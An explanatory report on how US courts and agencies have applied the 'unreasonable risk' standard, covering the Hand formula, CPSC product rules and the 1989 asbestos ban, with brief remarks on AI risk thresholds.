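# How Courts and Agencies Have Applied the "Unreasonable Risk" Standard, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI Risk Thresholds

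## What does "unreasonable risk" mean in law?

Under American safety law, federal agencies may restrict a product, order changes to it or ban it once they find that it poses an "unreasonable risk." Congress has used the phrase for cars, household goods, pesticides and industrial chemicals. The standard is qualitative, meaning that it is stated in words, and Congress has never attached a numerical limit on probability or expected harm to it. Roughly, a risk is unreasonable if it is too great given its likelihood and severity and, under many statutes, the cost of reducing it. Agencies and courts have had to work out the rest case by case since the 1960s.

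The vehicle safety act of September 9, 1966 came first. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Code (2015), is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines "motor vehicle safety" as performance that "protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident.

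In 1967 President Johnson and Congress set up a National Commission on Product Safety to study how well existing measures protected consumers from "unreasonable risk of injuries" in the home. The commission estimated that 20 million Americans were injured at home each year, according to the article *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1975). Congress wrote "unreasonable risk" into the law on hazardous toys in 1969. Three years later it passed the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which opens with the aim of protecting consumers "against unreasonable risk of injury from hazardous products". The act created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which still writes safety rules for products such as cribs and lawnmowers.

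The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the other two statutes. Slides from the Society for Risk Analysis' *Consideration of Unreasonable Risk under the Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act* set out their wording. Under the pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), EPA acts against "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The law defines that term as "any unreasonable risk to man or the environment" and has EPA consider both the harm and the good that using the pesticide does to the economy, society and the environment. The definition is circular, but it makes weighing costs and benefits part of the statute. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), EPA may restrict or ban any chemical that "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. It may take lesser measures, such as ordering a manufacturer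 to run tests, if the chemical "may present" such a risk.

### Why Congress left the phrase undefined

Congress explained the term most plainly in a 1969 Senate report on toy safety. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted the report in *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a case about bicycle rules. According to the report, the drafters added "unreasonable risk" to give the responsible official "greater discretion" in deciding which mechanical dangers called for a ban. Its example was bicycles, which can injure people but which no official would be likely to ban as a class. Before banning such a product, the official would consider how useful it was, how dangerous it was, and whether a designer could remove the danger. The committee thought this discretion would benefit manufacturers, which makes sense because without the word "unreasonable",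 almost anything with a sharp edge or a moving part would count as a hazard.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission* finds a similar test in the legislative history of the 1972 act. Under that test, an agency weighs a product's performance and availability against the frequency and severity of injury, "with an emphasis on health and safety".

Congress described the balancing most fully for chemicals. EPA's *Making a Finding on Unreasonableness of Risk* notes that TSCA does not define "unreasonable risk" and cites the legislative history, which describes weighing the probability, magnitude and severity of harm against the effect of a proposed restriction on society's access to the chemical's benefits. The longer passage reproduced in *The Unreasonable Risk of TSCA Reform* (2015), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, also lists whether substitutes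 exist that need no regulation and what other harm the restriction might do. Yet the House report on the bill disclaimed any intention "to involve the Administrator in any cost-benefit justifications". Congress wanted EPA to weigh costs without having to prove the result by calculation, but it left open how much calculation a court could require.

Congress again left the term undefined when it rewrote the chemicals law, TSCA, in 2016, and EPA has not settled on a definition either. Keller and Heckman, a law firm that manages an industry coalition on TSCA, recounts in *Toward a Definition of Unreasonable Risk of Injury to Health or the Environment* that the agency asked for comments on a definition in 2017, dropped the idea, and asked again in a 2025 proposal. The firm complains that EPA now treats nearly any risk as unreasonable, which leaves the adjective meaningless. Legal Planet points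 out, though, that most people will accept more danger from a substance that serves an important purpose, and that a loose standard can reflect this while a single fixed limit cannot.

### The Hand formula

The balancing comes from tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of that law, treats a risk as unreasonable when its magnitude outweighs "what the law regards as the utility of the act". Judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known version of the idea in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

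On January 4, 1944, men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of a tier of barges, which then broke loose and drifted downriver. One barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have discovered the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

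Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking away on an ordinary day, which would cause $50,000 in damage. The expected loss is $50 a day. If an attendant would prevent the whole loss, the owner is negligent for not hiring one at $30 a day, but not at $80 a day. If a storm raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss rises to $500 and the attendant is worth hiring at either wage. If the attendant could prevent only half the damage on an ordinary day, hiring one would reduce the expected loss by $25, so even the $30 attendant costs too much.

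Hand used no such figures. He said there could be no general rule about absent attendants, and held only that in a crowded wartime harbor, during the short days of January, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The legal scholar Richard W. Wright found that Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions between 1938 and 1949, never used it to decide whether someone was negligent, and essentially abandoned it in the last of them. In Wright's view, courts consider the parties' rights and their relationships to each other, and seldom add up total costs and benefits. The formula is therefore better read as a list of relevant factors than as a procedure that judges follow.

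Safety regulation still adopted its structure. In *Forester*, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may issue a rule if the severity of the injury, "factored by the likelihood of the injury", offsets the harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers. One of the bicycle rules at issue required caps or some other treatment on the ends of control cables, because frayed wire can puncture the skin. The injuries were trivial, but the fix was very cheap and did not interfere with riding, so the court accepted that the risk was unreasonable.

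The formula does not specify whose estimates to use. In a damages suit, a judge or jury estimates P after the accident, whereas a regulator has to estimate it beforehand, often for a product that the manufacturer knows far better.

The Hand formula also doesn't supply a value for a life. The barge and flour lost in Carroll Towing had market prices, but a death has none, so an agency that wants to include deaths in L, the size of the loss, must find a figure elsewhere or make the comparison qualitatively. Multiplying probability by loss also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand deaths as equal to one certain death, which many people would dispute.

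The formula is hardest to apply when the probability is unknown. If the chance that the barge breaks away could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the expected loss is between $50 and five cents, and the owner cannot use the formula to decide whether to pay $30 for an attendant. Congress partly addressed this problem for chemicals in TSCA, which directs EPA to require testing where a chemical may present an unreasonable risk and the data are too thin to judge. The act makes the chemical's manufacturers and processors responsible for developing the data. For consumer products, the 1969 Senate report quoted the chairman of the product safety commission, Arnold Elkind, who called it "primitive" to wait for deaths when an injury was clearly foreseeable. The D.C. Circuit relied on that passage when it held that the CPSC did not need a precise "body count" for each provision of a rule.

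### From finding to courtroom

The bicycle rules also show how an agency turns a finding of unreasonable risk into binding law. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration, which then regulated hazardous toys, began studying bicycle injuries in 1971. They collected hospital data, commissioned tests from the University of Iowa and Cornell Aeronautical Laboratories, and read the standards that industry bodies had drafted.

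In May 1973 the agency published a proposed rule for bicycles meant for children under 16 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies act, requires such a notice so that the public can respond. The CPSC took over the project days later and received 267 comments. In nearly half of them, commenters questioned how anyone would tell a child's bicycle from an adult's. The CPSC concluded that no workable line existed, and in July 1974 it published a final rule covering almost all bicycles.

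That rule never took effect in its original form. The Commission received another 50 comments, and many of the commenters warned that manufacturers needed more time to redesign and retool. The Commission then suspended the rule, held public meetings and proposed amendments twice. It published a second final version in November 1975, most of which took effect in May 1976. By then several manufacturers and trade associations had sued, but they withdrew one after another as the Commission amended the text. The main remaining challenger was John Forester, a writer and teacher on bicycle safety who represented himself and challenged sixteen provisions. The court ruled in 1977, six years after the first study.

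The court examines the rulemaking record, which is the evidence, analysis and public comments on which the agency based its rule. The conference report in the U.S. Senate's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) lists what the record includes under TSCA: the rule and its explanation, the findings that the statute requires, transcripts of oral presentations, written submissions, and any other information that EPA considered relevant and identified in a public notice on or before the day it issued the rule. A challenger has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The act allows additional evidence later, but an agency that has not done its analysis by the day it issues the final rule is in a weak position.

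### How closely courts look

The party with the burden of proof must produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In *Forester*, the CPSC had to determine that a risk was unreasonable and that there was "a sufficient nexus" between the rule and the hazard. The court then presumed the rule valid unless its opponents showed otherwise. The congressional negotiators who settled the text of TSCA wanted the same presumption for chemical rules. The strength of the presumption depends on the standard of review, and two standards matter here.

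Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally. The D.C. Circuit applied this test to the bicycle rules. It upheld a minimum strength for drive chains even though broken chains were not a current problem, because the Commission had explained that industry already followed the same standard and that chains weaken with age. The court sent back a minimum handlebar width of 14 inches after searching the record "in vain" for data showing that narrower handlebars had hurt anyone. It also sent back a limit on protruding parts, because the Commission had apparently not considered the usefulness of most of the equipment the limit would ban.

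Under substantial evidence review, a court asks whether the record as a whole contains enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the agency's finding. Congress chose this standard for rules under the Consumer Product Safety Act and for the main kinds of rule under TSCA. It did not apply to the bicycle rules, because the agency had issued them under the older hazardous substances law, but the judges said it might have changed the outcome for some provisions. According to the U.S. Senate conference report, the arbitrary-and-capricious test was traditional for rules of this kind, which mix facts with policy judgments. The negotiators chose substantial evidence review instead because they wanted courts to focus on whether the record supported EPA's action, though without substituting their own judgment for the agency's.

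*In Anticipation*, an article comparing the House and Senate versions of the 1976 bill, warned that courts often have difficulty reviewing decisions about risk, because such decisions concern the future while most lawsuits concern past events. A requirement for "findings" backed by substantial evidence is therefore hard for a judge to apply to a prediction.

Both tests concern an agency's facts and judgment. Who decides what a statute means is a separate question. From 1984 to 2024, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the text differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now use their own judgment on every question of law. They may still find an agency's interpretation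 persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since, but they no longer have to follow it just because the statute is ambiguous.

The decision left much of the earlier law in place. The Supreme Court noted that the APA requires deferential review of agencies' factfinding and policymaking. It also recognized that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, either by expressly leaving it a term to define or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." A reviewing court must then set the boundaries of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) adds that *Chevron* never governed standard-setting under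 authority that Congress had expressly delegated.

"Unreasonable" is close enough to "reasonable" that an agency has a strong argument for discretion over which risks qualify. Its argument for discretion over which factors it may consider is weaker. Whether cost counts, or whether a statute covers a given product, looks like a question of law. *Forester* involved both kinds of question. The judges gave "great deference" to the CPSC's view that the hazardous substances law allowed it to dictate design as well as performance, but today a court would have to decide that point for itself. A court would probably treat the finding that frayed cable ends posed an unreasonable risk much as the judges did in 1977.

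Legislators writing laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face the same drafting choice that Congress faced with toys and chemicals. They can fix a probability of disaster above which a developer must act, or they can use an adjective and leave a company, an agency or a judge to decide what probability is too high. Several American laws and bills have so far used a number for the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and words like "foreseeable" and "material" for its likelihood. In the terms of Hand's formula, they specify L and leave P open. A numerical limit on likelihood would be hard to apply because catastrophes caused by AI have no record comparable to the hospital records that bicycle regulators could consult.

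## What did courts demand of consumer product safety rules?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has defended its safety rules in court since the 1970s, with mixed results. Judges have agreed that even a very rare injury can be an unreasonable risk if it is severe enough. They have been much less willing to uphold a rule when the Commission could not use data that fit the product to estimate how much harm the rule would prevent.

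### Bicycles and pool slides

The bicycle case, *Forester*, went fairly well for the Commission. Judge MacKinnon sent back only the limits on handlebars and protruding parts, a heat test for brake pads, and a rule about pedal treads. The Commission had justified the limit on protrusions with data showing that 85 percent of bicycle injuries were cuts, bruises, scrapes and fractures, but the data didn't show which parts of a bicycle caused them. Forester pointed out that nearly all injured riders have hit something, usually the ground or another vehicle. The heat test covered hand brakes but not coaster brakes, which a rider works by pedaling backward, although Forester had submitted test results showing that coaster brakes overheated too. The judges could not tell what kind of pedal the Commission meant in the tread rule.

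The court required little proof when a fix was cheap, as with the frayed cable ends. It also let the Commission ban the sale of new bicycles with missing spokes, with hardly any evidence to support the ban.

The Commission's first safety standard under the 1972 act covered swimming pool slides. Some people, mostly adults trying a slide for the first time, had been paralyzed after going down headfirst and hitting the bottom of the pool. The Commission could find no more than 11 such cases over six years, with more than 350,000 slides in use. An industry estimate put the risk to slide users at about one in ten million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning. Measured per slide, the risk seems much greater, at roughly one case a year for every 190,000 slides.

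The standard required warning signs that mentioned paralysis. It also recommended placing large slides in deep water and, because small children might drown there, required a chain across the ladder to keep them off. Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, the company that had made 95 percent of the slides in use, challenged the signs and the chain. In an opinion by Judge Roney (1978), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the signs, the chain and the installation instructions. The rest of the standard stayed in force.

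Although paralysis was unlikely, Roney wrote that it was so severe that "virtually any standard which actually promised to reduce it" would seem reasonably necessary. The problem was that the Commission had little evidence that its remedies would work. It had not tested its signs. A member of the industry committee that drafted the standard had spent two days testing an earlier version, and reported that few readers "did more than glance" at the message. The evidence for the ladder chain was even weaker. A consultant had tried one out on his neighbors' children at his backyard pool.

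The Commission had also mishandled its evidence on costs. Its consultants delivered their economic study two weeks after public comment closed, and the staff report based on that study predicted a loss of 20 percent of sales over six years. Nobody outside the agency had a realistic chance to dispute the figures before the Commission issued the rule. They were the only evidence of the signs' effect on sales, and the court refused to rely on them.

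Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought the majority had required too much proof that the warning signs would work. In his view, it takes little proof to show that some first-time sliders will read a warning and act on it, and a sign that helps only some of them still reduces the risk. He would have rejected the signs on the cost evidence alone. His view of the signs is more persuasive, because the evidence the majority relied on showed mainly that their effect would be limited. The majority had better reason to want a proper test of the ladder chain, because a mistake there could drown a child.

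### Lawn mowers

Two years later, in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Gee, 1980), the same court upheld nearly all of a much more expensive rule. Power mower blades were injuring about 77,000 people a year, about 9,900 of whom lost at least a finger or toe. The Commission required a blade that stops within three seconds after the operator lets go of the handle, shields that keep feet away from the blade, and a warning label. The court accepted a calculation that comes close to stating the Hand formula in dollars.

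The Commission estimated that the standard would add $35 to the price of a mower, or about $4.40 for each of the eight years it would last. With some 40 million mowers in use, an owner had about a 1 in 520 chance each year of an injury costing $3,300. The Commission expected the standard to prevent 83 percent of that cost. The comparison, per mower per year, was therefore

$4.40 < 0.83 × (1/520) × $3,300 ≈ $5.30

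The gain was only 90 cents, and it would have vanished if the safety features had prevented less than about 69 percent of the injury cost. But the Commission had left out pain and suffering, which are presumably a large part of the harm from an amputated finger. The court saw no need to decide whether the agency had to put a dollar value on them, since the rule's benefits exceeded its costs even without them.

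Manufacturers called the three-second limit too strict, while a consumer advocate, John Hayward, wanted two seconds or less. The Commission had time-and-motion studies of how long people took to reach the blade after letting go of the handle. In one study the times ranged from 2.0 to 3.5 seconds, so a three-second limit would protect many operators but not all. Gee upheld the limit because a faster stop would have cost more and at least two manufacturers were already selling mowers that complied.

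Gee did strike down one requirement, a test of whether a foot-shaped probe could reach the blade through the grass discharge chute. In a study of 36 foot injuries, one occurred when an operator put a foot in the chute while holding the handle. The sample was not random, and the court would not infer a rate from a single accident. It said the evidence an agency needs depends on the severity of the injury. For an extremely severe injury, even "a very remote possibility" could be unreasonable if the remedy were effective and cheap. A crushed toe was serious but not extremely severe, so the Commission had to show that it was significantly likely.

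Yet the court upheld a strength test for the shields without any count of injuries from broken shields. The Commission had already proved that blades were injuring feet, and the test only ensured that the shields would hold together. Gee wrote that the Commission may not establish an unreasonable risk by common sense or speculation, but has considerable discretion in choosing a remedy. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the pool slide case, in which the court faulted the remedies, but the margin for error helps explain the difference. The mower standard would still have prevented thousands of injuries if the Commission had badly overestimated its effect. The pool slide signs could have prevented fewer than two cases of paralysis a year at most, which left little room for a similar mistake.

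The mower standard took effect in June 1982. From 2013 through 2015, emergency rooms treated an average of 35,000 people a year for injuries of all kinds from walk-behind mowers, according to the CPSC. That is less than half the earlier figure of 77,000, which counted only injuries from contact with the blade. The standard probably accounts for some of the decline, but mowers and the way people use them have changed in other ways since the 1970s.

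### Foam insulation

In 1982 the Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. Residents complained of sore eyes, coughs and headaches, and a laboratory study had found that high doses of formaldehyde caused nasal cancer in rats. The Fifth Circuit, again the reviewing court, vacated the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Clark, 1983).

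To estimate the cancer risk, the Commission had first collected formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, which averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 in a set of homes without the foam. It then entered the measurements and the results of the rat study into a computer model called Global 79. In that study, 240 rats breathed air with an average of 14.3 parts per million, nearly 180 times the level in the homes, and 103 of them developed nasal cancer. The model put the added risk for someone who lived in an insulated home for nine years at between zero and 51 in a million.

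Clark found both stages defective. The sample could not represent the average home because 827 of the 1,164 homes belonged to people who had complained. The single study of 240 rats had too large a margin of error for the way the Commission used it. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," the court wrote. It said the predicted risk would have changed drastically if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed tumors.

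The first criticism is hard to answer, and the Commission did not explain its choice of homes. The second is weaker. In a simple proportional extrapolation, 20 more or fewer rats with cancer would change the estimate by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in extrapolating from rats to people. Global 79 was more complicated, but Clark gave no recalculated figure. A better reason for doubt was that rats exposed to 5.6 and 2.0 parts per million had not developed a statistically significant number of cancers. The estimate for homes therefore depended on an assumption about the effects of low doses, which the court called controversial and declined to rule on.

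The manufacturers cited eleven studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. The court did not accept these as proof of safety, because studies of that size would probably miss a risk of 1 in 20,000 and they had not tracked how much formaldehyde the workers breathed. The evidence on both sides was therefore inconclusive, and the Commission lost because it had to justify the ban.

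The Commission's evidence on the coughs and headaches was also insufficient. The court accepted that the complaints revealed "a real problem", but they did not show how many residents would fall ill. The Commission cited a finding by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences that somewhat less than 20 percent of people might react at 0.25 parts per million, a level well above that in most insulated homes. Clark held that predicting how likely an injury is, "at least in general terms," is essential to deciding whether the risk is unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit had not required a count of injuries in *Forester*, but the Fifth Circuit requires an agency to at least estimate how often injuries will occur. The same court applied a similarly demanding approach to EPA's asbestos ban eight years later.

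### The 1981 amendments

While the Commission was preparing the foam ban, Congress changed the procedure for future rules. Under the original act, the Commission invited outsiders to offer to develop a standard, and the pool industry drafted the rule for pool slides through this process. The Commission had to make findings about the risk, the public's need for the product, and the rule's effect on the product's price and usefulness, but according to Roney, it did not have to conduct "an elaborate cost-benefit analysis."

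In August 1981, as part of a large budget law, Congress abolished the system of outside offers and added requirements that the Commission must meet before it can issue a rule. Ebel (2016), in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, and Moritz (2025), in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, both set out the sequence as it now stands:

1. The Commission makes findings about the degree and nature of the risk, the products affected, the public's need for them, the rule's effect on their usefulness, cost and availability, and ways to reduce the risk with less disruption to business.
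2. It uses those findings to analyze the rule's costs and benefits.
3. It decides whether the rule is in the public interest and reasonably necessary to deal with an unreasonable risk, and whether the benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs.
4. If industry already has a voluntary standard, the Commission must conclude either that the standard would not adequately reduce the risk or that too few companies would follow it.
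5. It must conclude that the rule is the least burdensome requirement that would prevent or adequately reduce the risk.

A ban needs one more finding, that no feasible safety standard would protect the public.

Much of this was already law in practice. The first step largely repeats the original act, and Roney had asked in 1978 whether the benefit of the warning signs bore a reasonable relationship to their disadvantages. The 1979 mower rule came with a full comparison of costs and benefits.

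Congress changed the last two steps more in 1981. In the mower case, Gee had left open whether a rule could be "reasonably necessary" if the Commission did not allow other measures that would work equally well. Congress responded by requiring the Commission to show that no less burdensome requirement would be adequate. It also reversed the role of voluntary standards. In *Forester* and *Southland Mower*, the Commission had used them as evidence in its favor, since a requirement that industry already followed was unlikely to be unreasonable. The strength test for mower shields, for example, was much like one in a standard that industry followed almost universally. After 1981, a manufacturer could cite such compliance as a reason not to have a federal rule.

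### The magnet rules

The best evidence of what the amended act requires comes from two rules on magnet sets. Around 2009, companies began selling small, very strong magnets in the United States as desk toys, in sets of 100 to 200. If a child swallows two of them, they can clamp together through the walls of the intestine and cut off the blood supply. The Commission's first rule, issued in 2014, limited the size and strength of magnets in these sets. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, vacated it in 2016 by two votes to one.

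The Commission claimed the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year and save $28.6 million. Ebel found that the injury estimate rested on 86 emergency room reports, of which only nine definitely involved the magnet sets. The other 77 "possibly" did, because they contained phrases such as "magnetic ball." The true number of injuries could therefore be anywhere between 90 and 900 a year, and the Commission had given the court no way to narrow the range.

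The data also stopped in June 2012. By July, pressure from the Commission had led ten of the thirteen largest distributors to agree to stop selling the sets. Sales totaled 2.7 million from 2009 to 2012, then fell to fewer than 25,000 a year. Incidents reported directly to the agency dropped from 52 in 2012 to 2 in 2014. The Commission responded that the earlier period best represented a market without its intervention. That baseline was defensible, but the agency justified it in one sentence and did not explain why injuries would rise again without a new rule. It had also ignored comments from physicists and teachers who said they used the magnets in research and in class.

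The reporter Helen Christophi wrote that the dissenting judge, Robert Bacharach, thought "the record sufficed" to find an unreasonable risk. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Gravely Concerned with Court Ruling Overturning Ban on High-Powered Magnets* (2016), consumer groups and pediatricians expressed "grave concerns" about the ruling. Later data partly supported these concerns. Magnet ingestions had fallen while the rule was in place and surged after the court vacated it.

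The Commission tried again in 2022 with a rule that covered magnetic jewelry and other amusements as well as magnet sets. This time it counted only injuries that it could clearly link to these products. It found more than 700 medically treated injuries a year between 2017 and 2021, at an annual cost of $51.8 million. It estimated that injuries it could not clearly link to them cost another $167.9 million, but left these out of the main comparison. It estimated that the rule would cost buyers and sellers between $2 million and $35 million. Even at $35 million, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about two-thirds of the $51.8 million in harm.

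Moritz upheld the rule in March 2025. The industry groups objected that the injury data included children who had swallowed a single magnet, which is usually harmless, and did not record how strong the magnets were. She replied that hospital admissions made up $41.7 million of the $51.8 million, and that children who swallow one weak magnet rarely need to be admitted. When the groups called the cost estimate guesswork, she noted that the Commission had asked the public for better sales data and received none. In a 2021 case about media ownership, the Supreme Court had held that an agency may make a reasonable prediction from the data it has if nobody supplies anything better.

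The Commission had also learned from the other criticisms. It exempted magnets sold only for educational, research and industrial use. It also examined six voluntary standards and explained the gap in each. Some relied on warning labels, which do little good once a child finds a loose magnet. Others covered only products meant for younger children, although those children also get hold of products made for teenagers and adults. No existing standard limited the strength of magnets in amusements for people aged 14 and over. About ten years passed between the first proposal and the second final rule, and the lawsuit lasted more than two years after that.

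Both magnet opinions also slightly lowered the standard that rules must meet, at least in the Tenth Circuit. In the pool slide case, the Fifth Circuit had read "substantial evidence" as requiring closer scrutiny than the arbitrary-and-capricious test, as Congress had said it intended. The Tenth Circuit held that the two tests are the same when a court checks whether the facts support a rule. It still struck down the first magnet rule, so the name of the test seems to matter less than how carefully the agency addresses weaknesses in its data.

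### Window cords

The D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule on window blind cords in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023). Cords on blinds and shades strangle about nine young children a year in the United States. An industry standard already required most ready-made blinds to have no accessible long cords, and in 2022 the Commission extended similar requirements to custom-made blinds.

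The court vacated the rule, even though nobody seriously doubted that the hazard was real. The Commission had not given the public a proper chance to comment on the incident data behind the rule, had made errors in comparing costs and benefits, and had not justified giving manufacturers only about six months to comply. The first failing closely resembles the one in the pool slide case 45 years earlier, when an economic report came late.

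### What the surviving rules had

For both the mower rule and the second magnet rule, the Commission drew its injury estimates from a national sample of emergency room reports and could link those injuries to the product it was regulating. It compared costs and benefits in dollars, using assumptions that understated the benefits: it left out pain and suffering for the mower rule and injuries from unidentified magnets for the magnet rule. It also let critics challenge the main figures before it issued each rule.

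Courts did not require certainty. Moritz conceded that the magnet data were imperfect and probably always would be, and the Commission itself had called its estimate of the benefits "uncertain." But unlike with the first magnet rule, the uncertainty did not affect the answer, because the benefits exceeded the costs at every value the Commission tried. By contrast, the Commission's range for the cancer risk in the foam case began at zero.

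These are only a few cases, though, and different judges might have decided some of them differently. Judge Bacharach, for example, would have upheld the first magnet rule on the existing record. The rules that survived also addressed injuries that happen hundreds or thousands of times a year. The Commission has never had to defend a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened. The closest case involved a cancer risk inferred from rats, and the Commission lost.

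### Too much discretion, or too little?

Some critics think the phrase "unreasonable risk" gives the Commission far too much freedom. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that litigates against government regulation, told the agency that it has "vast discretion to decide exactly what level of risk is acceptable." The group wants a clear definition of "unreasonable" because, it argues, the agency otherwise tolerates familiar products and acts against unfamiliar ones with the same hazards. Its main example is cribs. It says that misuse accounted for 82 percent of crib-related deaths from 2002 to 2021, yet the Commission treats cribs as safe for sleep while trying to remove other infant products because parents might misuse them.

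The inconsistency may well be real, but most of the foundation's evidence concerns recalls, in which the Commission acts against a particular product under a different legal test. The complaint is less convincing for safety rules, since courts have struck down several of them for lack of evidence. A definition would not have helped the Commission in the foam or magnet cases. The judges in both cases wanted to know how many people the product was hurting, and they would have needed to know that under almost any definition.

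Robert Adler, a commissioner from 2009 to 2021, made the opposite complaint, that the findings Congress added in 1981 had nearly stopped the Commission from making rules. The Commission's output partly supports this view. Between 1973 and 1981 it issued roughly ten standards and bans under the 1972 act, on products including matchbooks, architectural glass and lead paint. By Adler's count, it issued only about nine in the three decades after the amendments.

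It is less clear that the amendments caused the decline. The Commission went from close to 1,000 employees in 1980 to around 400 by 2007, and Clark already noted its "ever-tightening budgetary constraints" in 1983. The Reagan administration wanted little new regulation, and courts had begun striking down provisions before 1981. Congress had also told the Commission to rely on voluntary standards where they were good enough, so it intended for some of the missing rules not to be written.

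A 2008 change in the law offers a better test of whether the ordinary procedure slowed the Commission. Congress made an industry toy standard mandatory and directed the Commission to do the same for standards on cribs, strollers and other nursery products, without making the findings required since 1981. The Commission issued more than twenty such rules in about a dozen years, which is strong evidence that the ordinary procedure did slow it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress also set deadlines and the Commission could start from standards that industry had already written.

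If the amendments slowed the Commission, they probably did so mostly before any case reached a judge. The foam ban and the first magnet rule both failed at an earlier stage of review, on the estimate of the risk, rather than on the least burdensome requirement. But the Commission has a small staff and must prepare all the findings for every rule, including rules that nobody challenges. The second magnet rule shows how much work that takes.

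### The Commission in 2026

Under the statute, the President may remove the Commission's five members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The challengers to the second magnet rule argued that this protection is unconstitutional. Moritz rejected the argument, relying on a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, although the government had switched to the challengers' side after oral argument.

The protection has since had little practical effect. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025, and in July the Supreme Court allowed the removals to stand while the litigation continued. Another member left in August, so the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, was the only commissioner at the start of 2026. The administration has also proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services.

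A new rule must still meet the same requirements, and manufacturers now have a further ground for challenging one. The act ordinarily requires a quorum of three members, or two in some circumstances, so a manufacturer could argue that one commissioner has no power to issue a rule. Meanwhile, the Commission has turned to reducing its existing rules. When it asked the public in 2025 how to lighten regulatory burdens, the Pacific Legal Foundation suggested starting with rules that rest on Congress's broadest grants of authority.

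## Why did the 1989 asbestos ban fail in court?

In July 1989 EPA found that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk and used TSCA to ban almost every product that contained it. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, which had earlier rejected the ban on foam insulation, vacated most of the asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges did not doubt that asbestos kills people, but they ruled against EPA mainly because it had not calculated what milder restrictions would achieve and had not properly studied the dangers of asbestos substitutes.

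### Ten years from notice to ban

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in brakes, gaskets, water pipe, roofing and floor tile. People who inhale the fibers can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma (a rare cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen). The cancers usually appear 20 years or more after exposure.

EPA announced in October 1979 that it was considering an asbestos rule, but took another ten years to issue one. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the agency's archived files to explain the delay. From 1981 to 1983, the agency's leaders tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. Staff then drafted two rules, but in 1984 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) refused to release them. OMB wanted the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces,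 to handle asbestos. It also told EPA to put a dollar value on the lives saved, discount future benefits at 10 percent a year, and analyze about 30 uses of asbestos separately.

OMB gave way after a congressional investigation, and EPA proposed a single rule in January 1986. The original TSCA required hearings and cross-examination as well as written comments, and these took much of the next three years. By Rothschild's count, the voluntary talks, OMB's obstruction and the hearing procedures used up nearly seven of the ten years.

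EPA's final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), covered about 94 percent of American asbestos consumption and took effect in three stages. Manufacturers had to stop making roofing felt, floor tile, cement sheet and asbestos clothing by August 1990. The ban would extend to most gaskets, clutch parts and brakes for new cars in 1993, and to cement pipe, shingles, coatings, paper and replacement brakes in 1996.

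EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 202 cancers, nearly all of them fatal, at a cost of $459 million, or $807 million if substitutes did not become cheaper over time. Three years earlier, the agency had expected to prevent about 1,000 cancers. The estimate fell partly because companies were already abandoning asbestos. American consumption dropped from about 240,000 metric tons in 1984 to less than 85,000 in 1987. The delay weakened EPA's case by leaving fewer deaths for a ban to prevent.

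### No figures for milder measures

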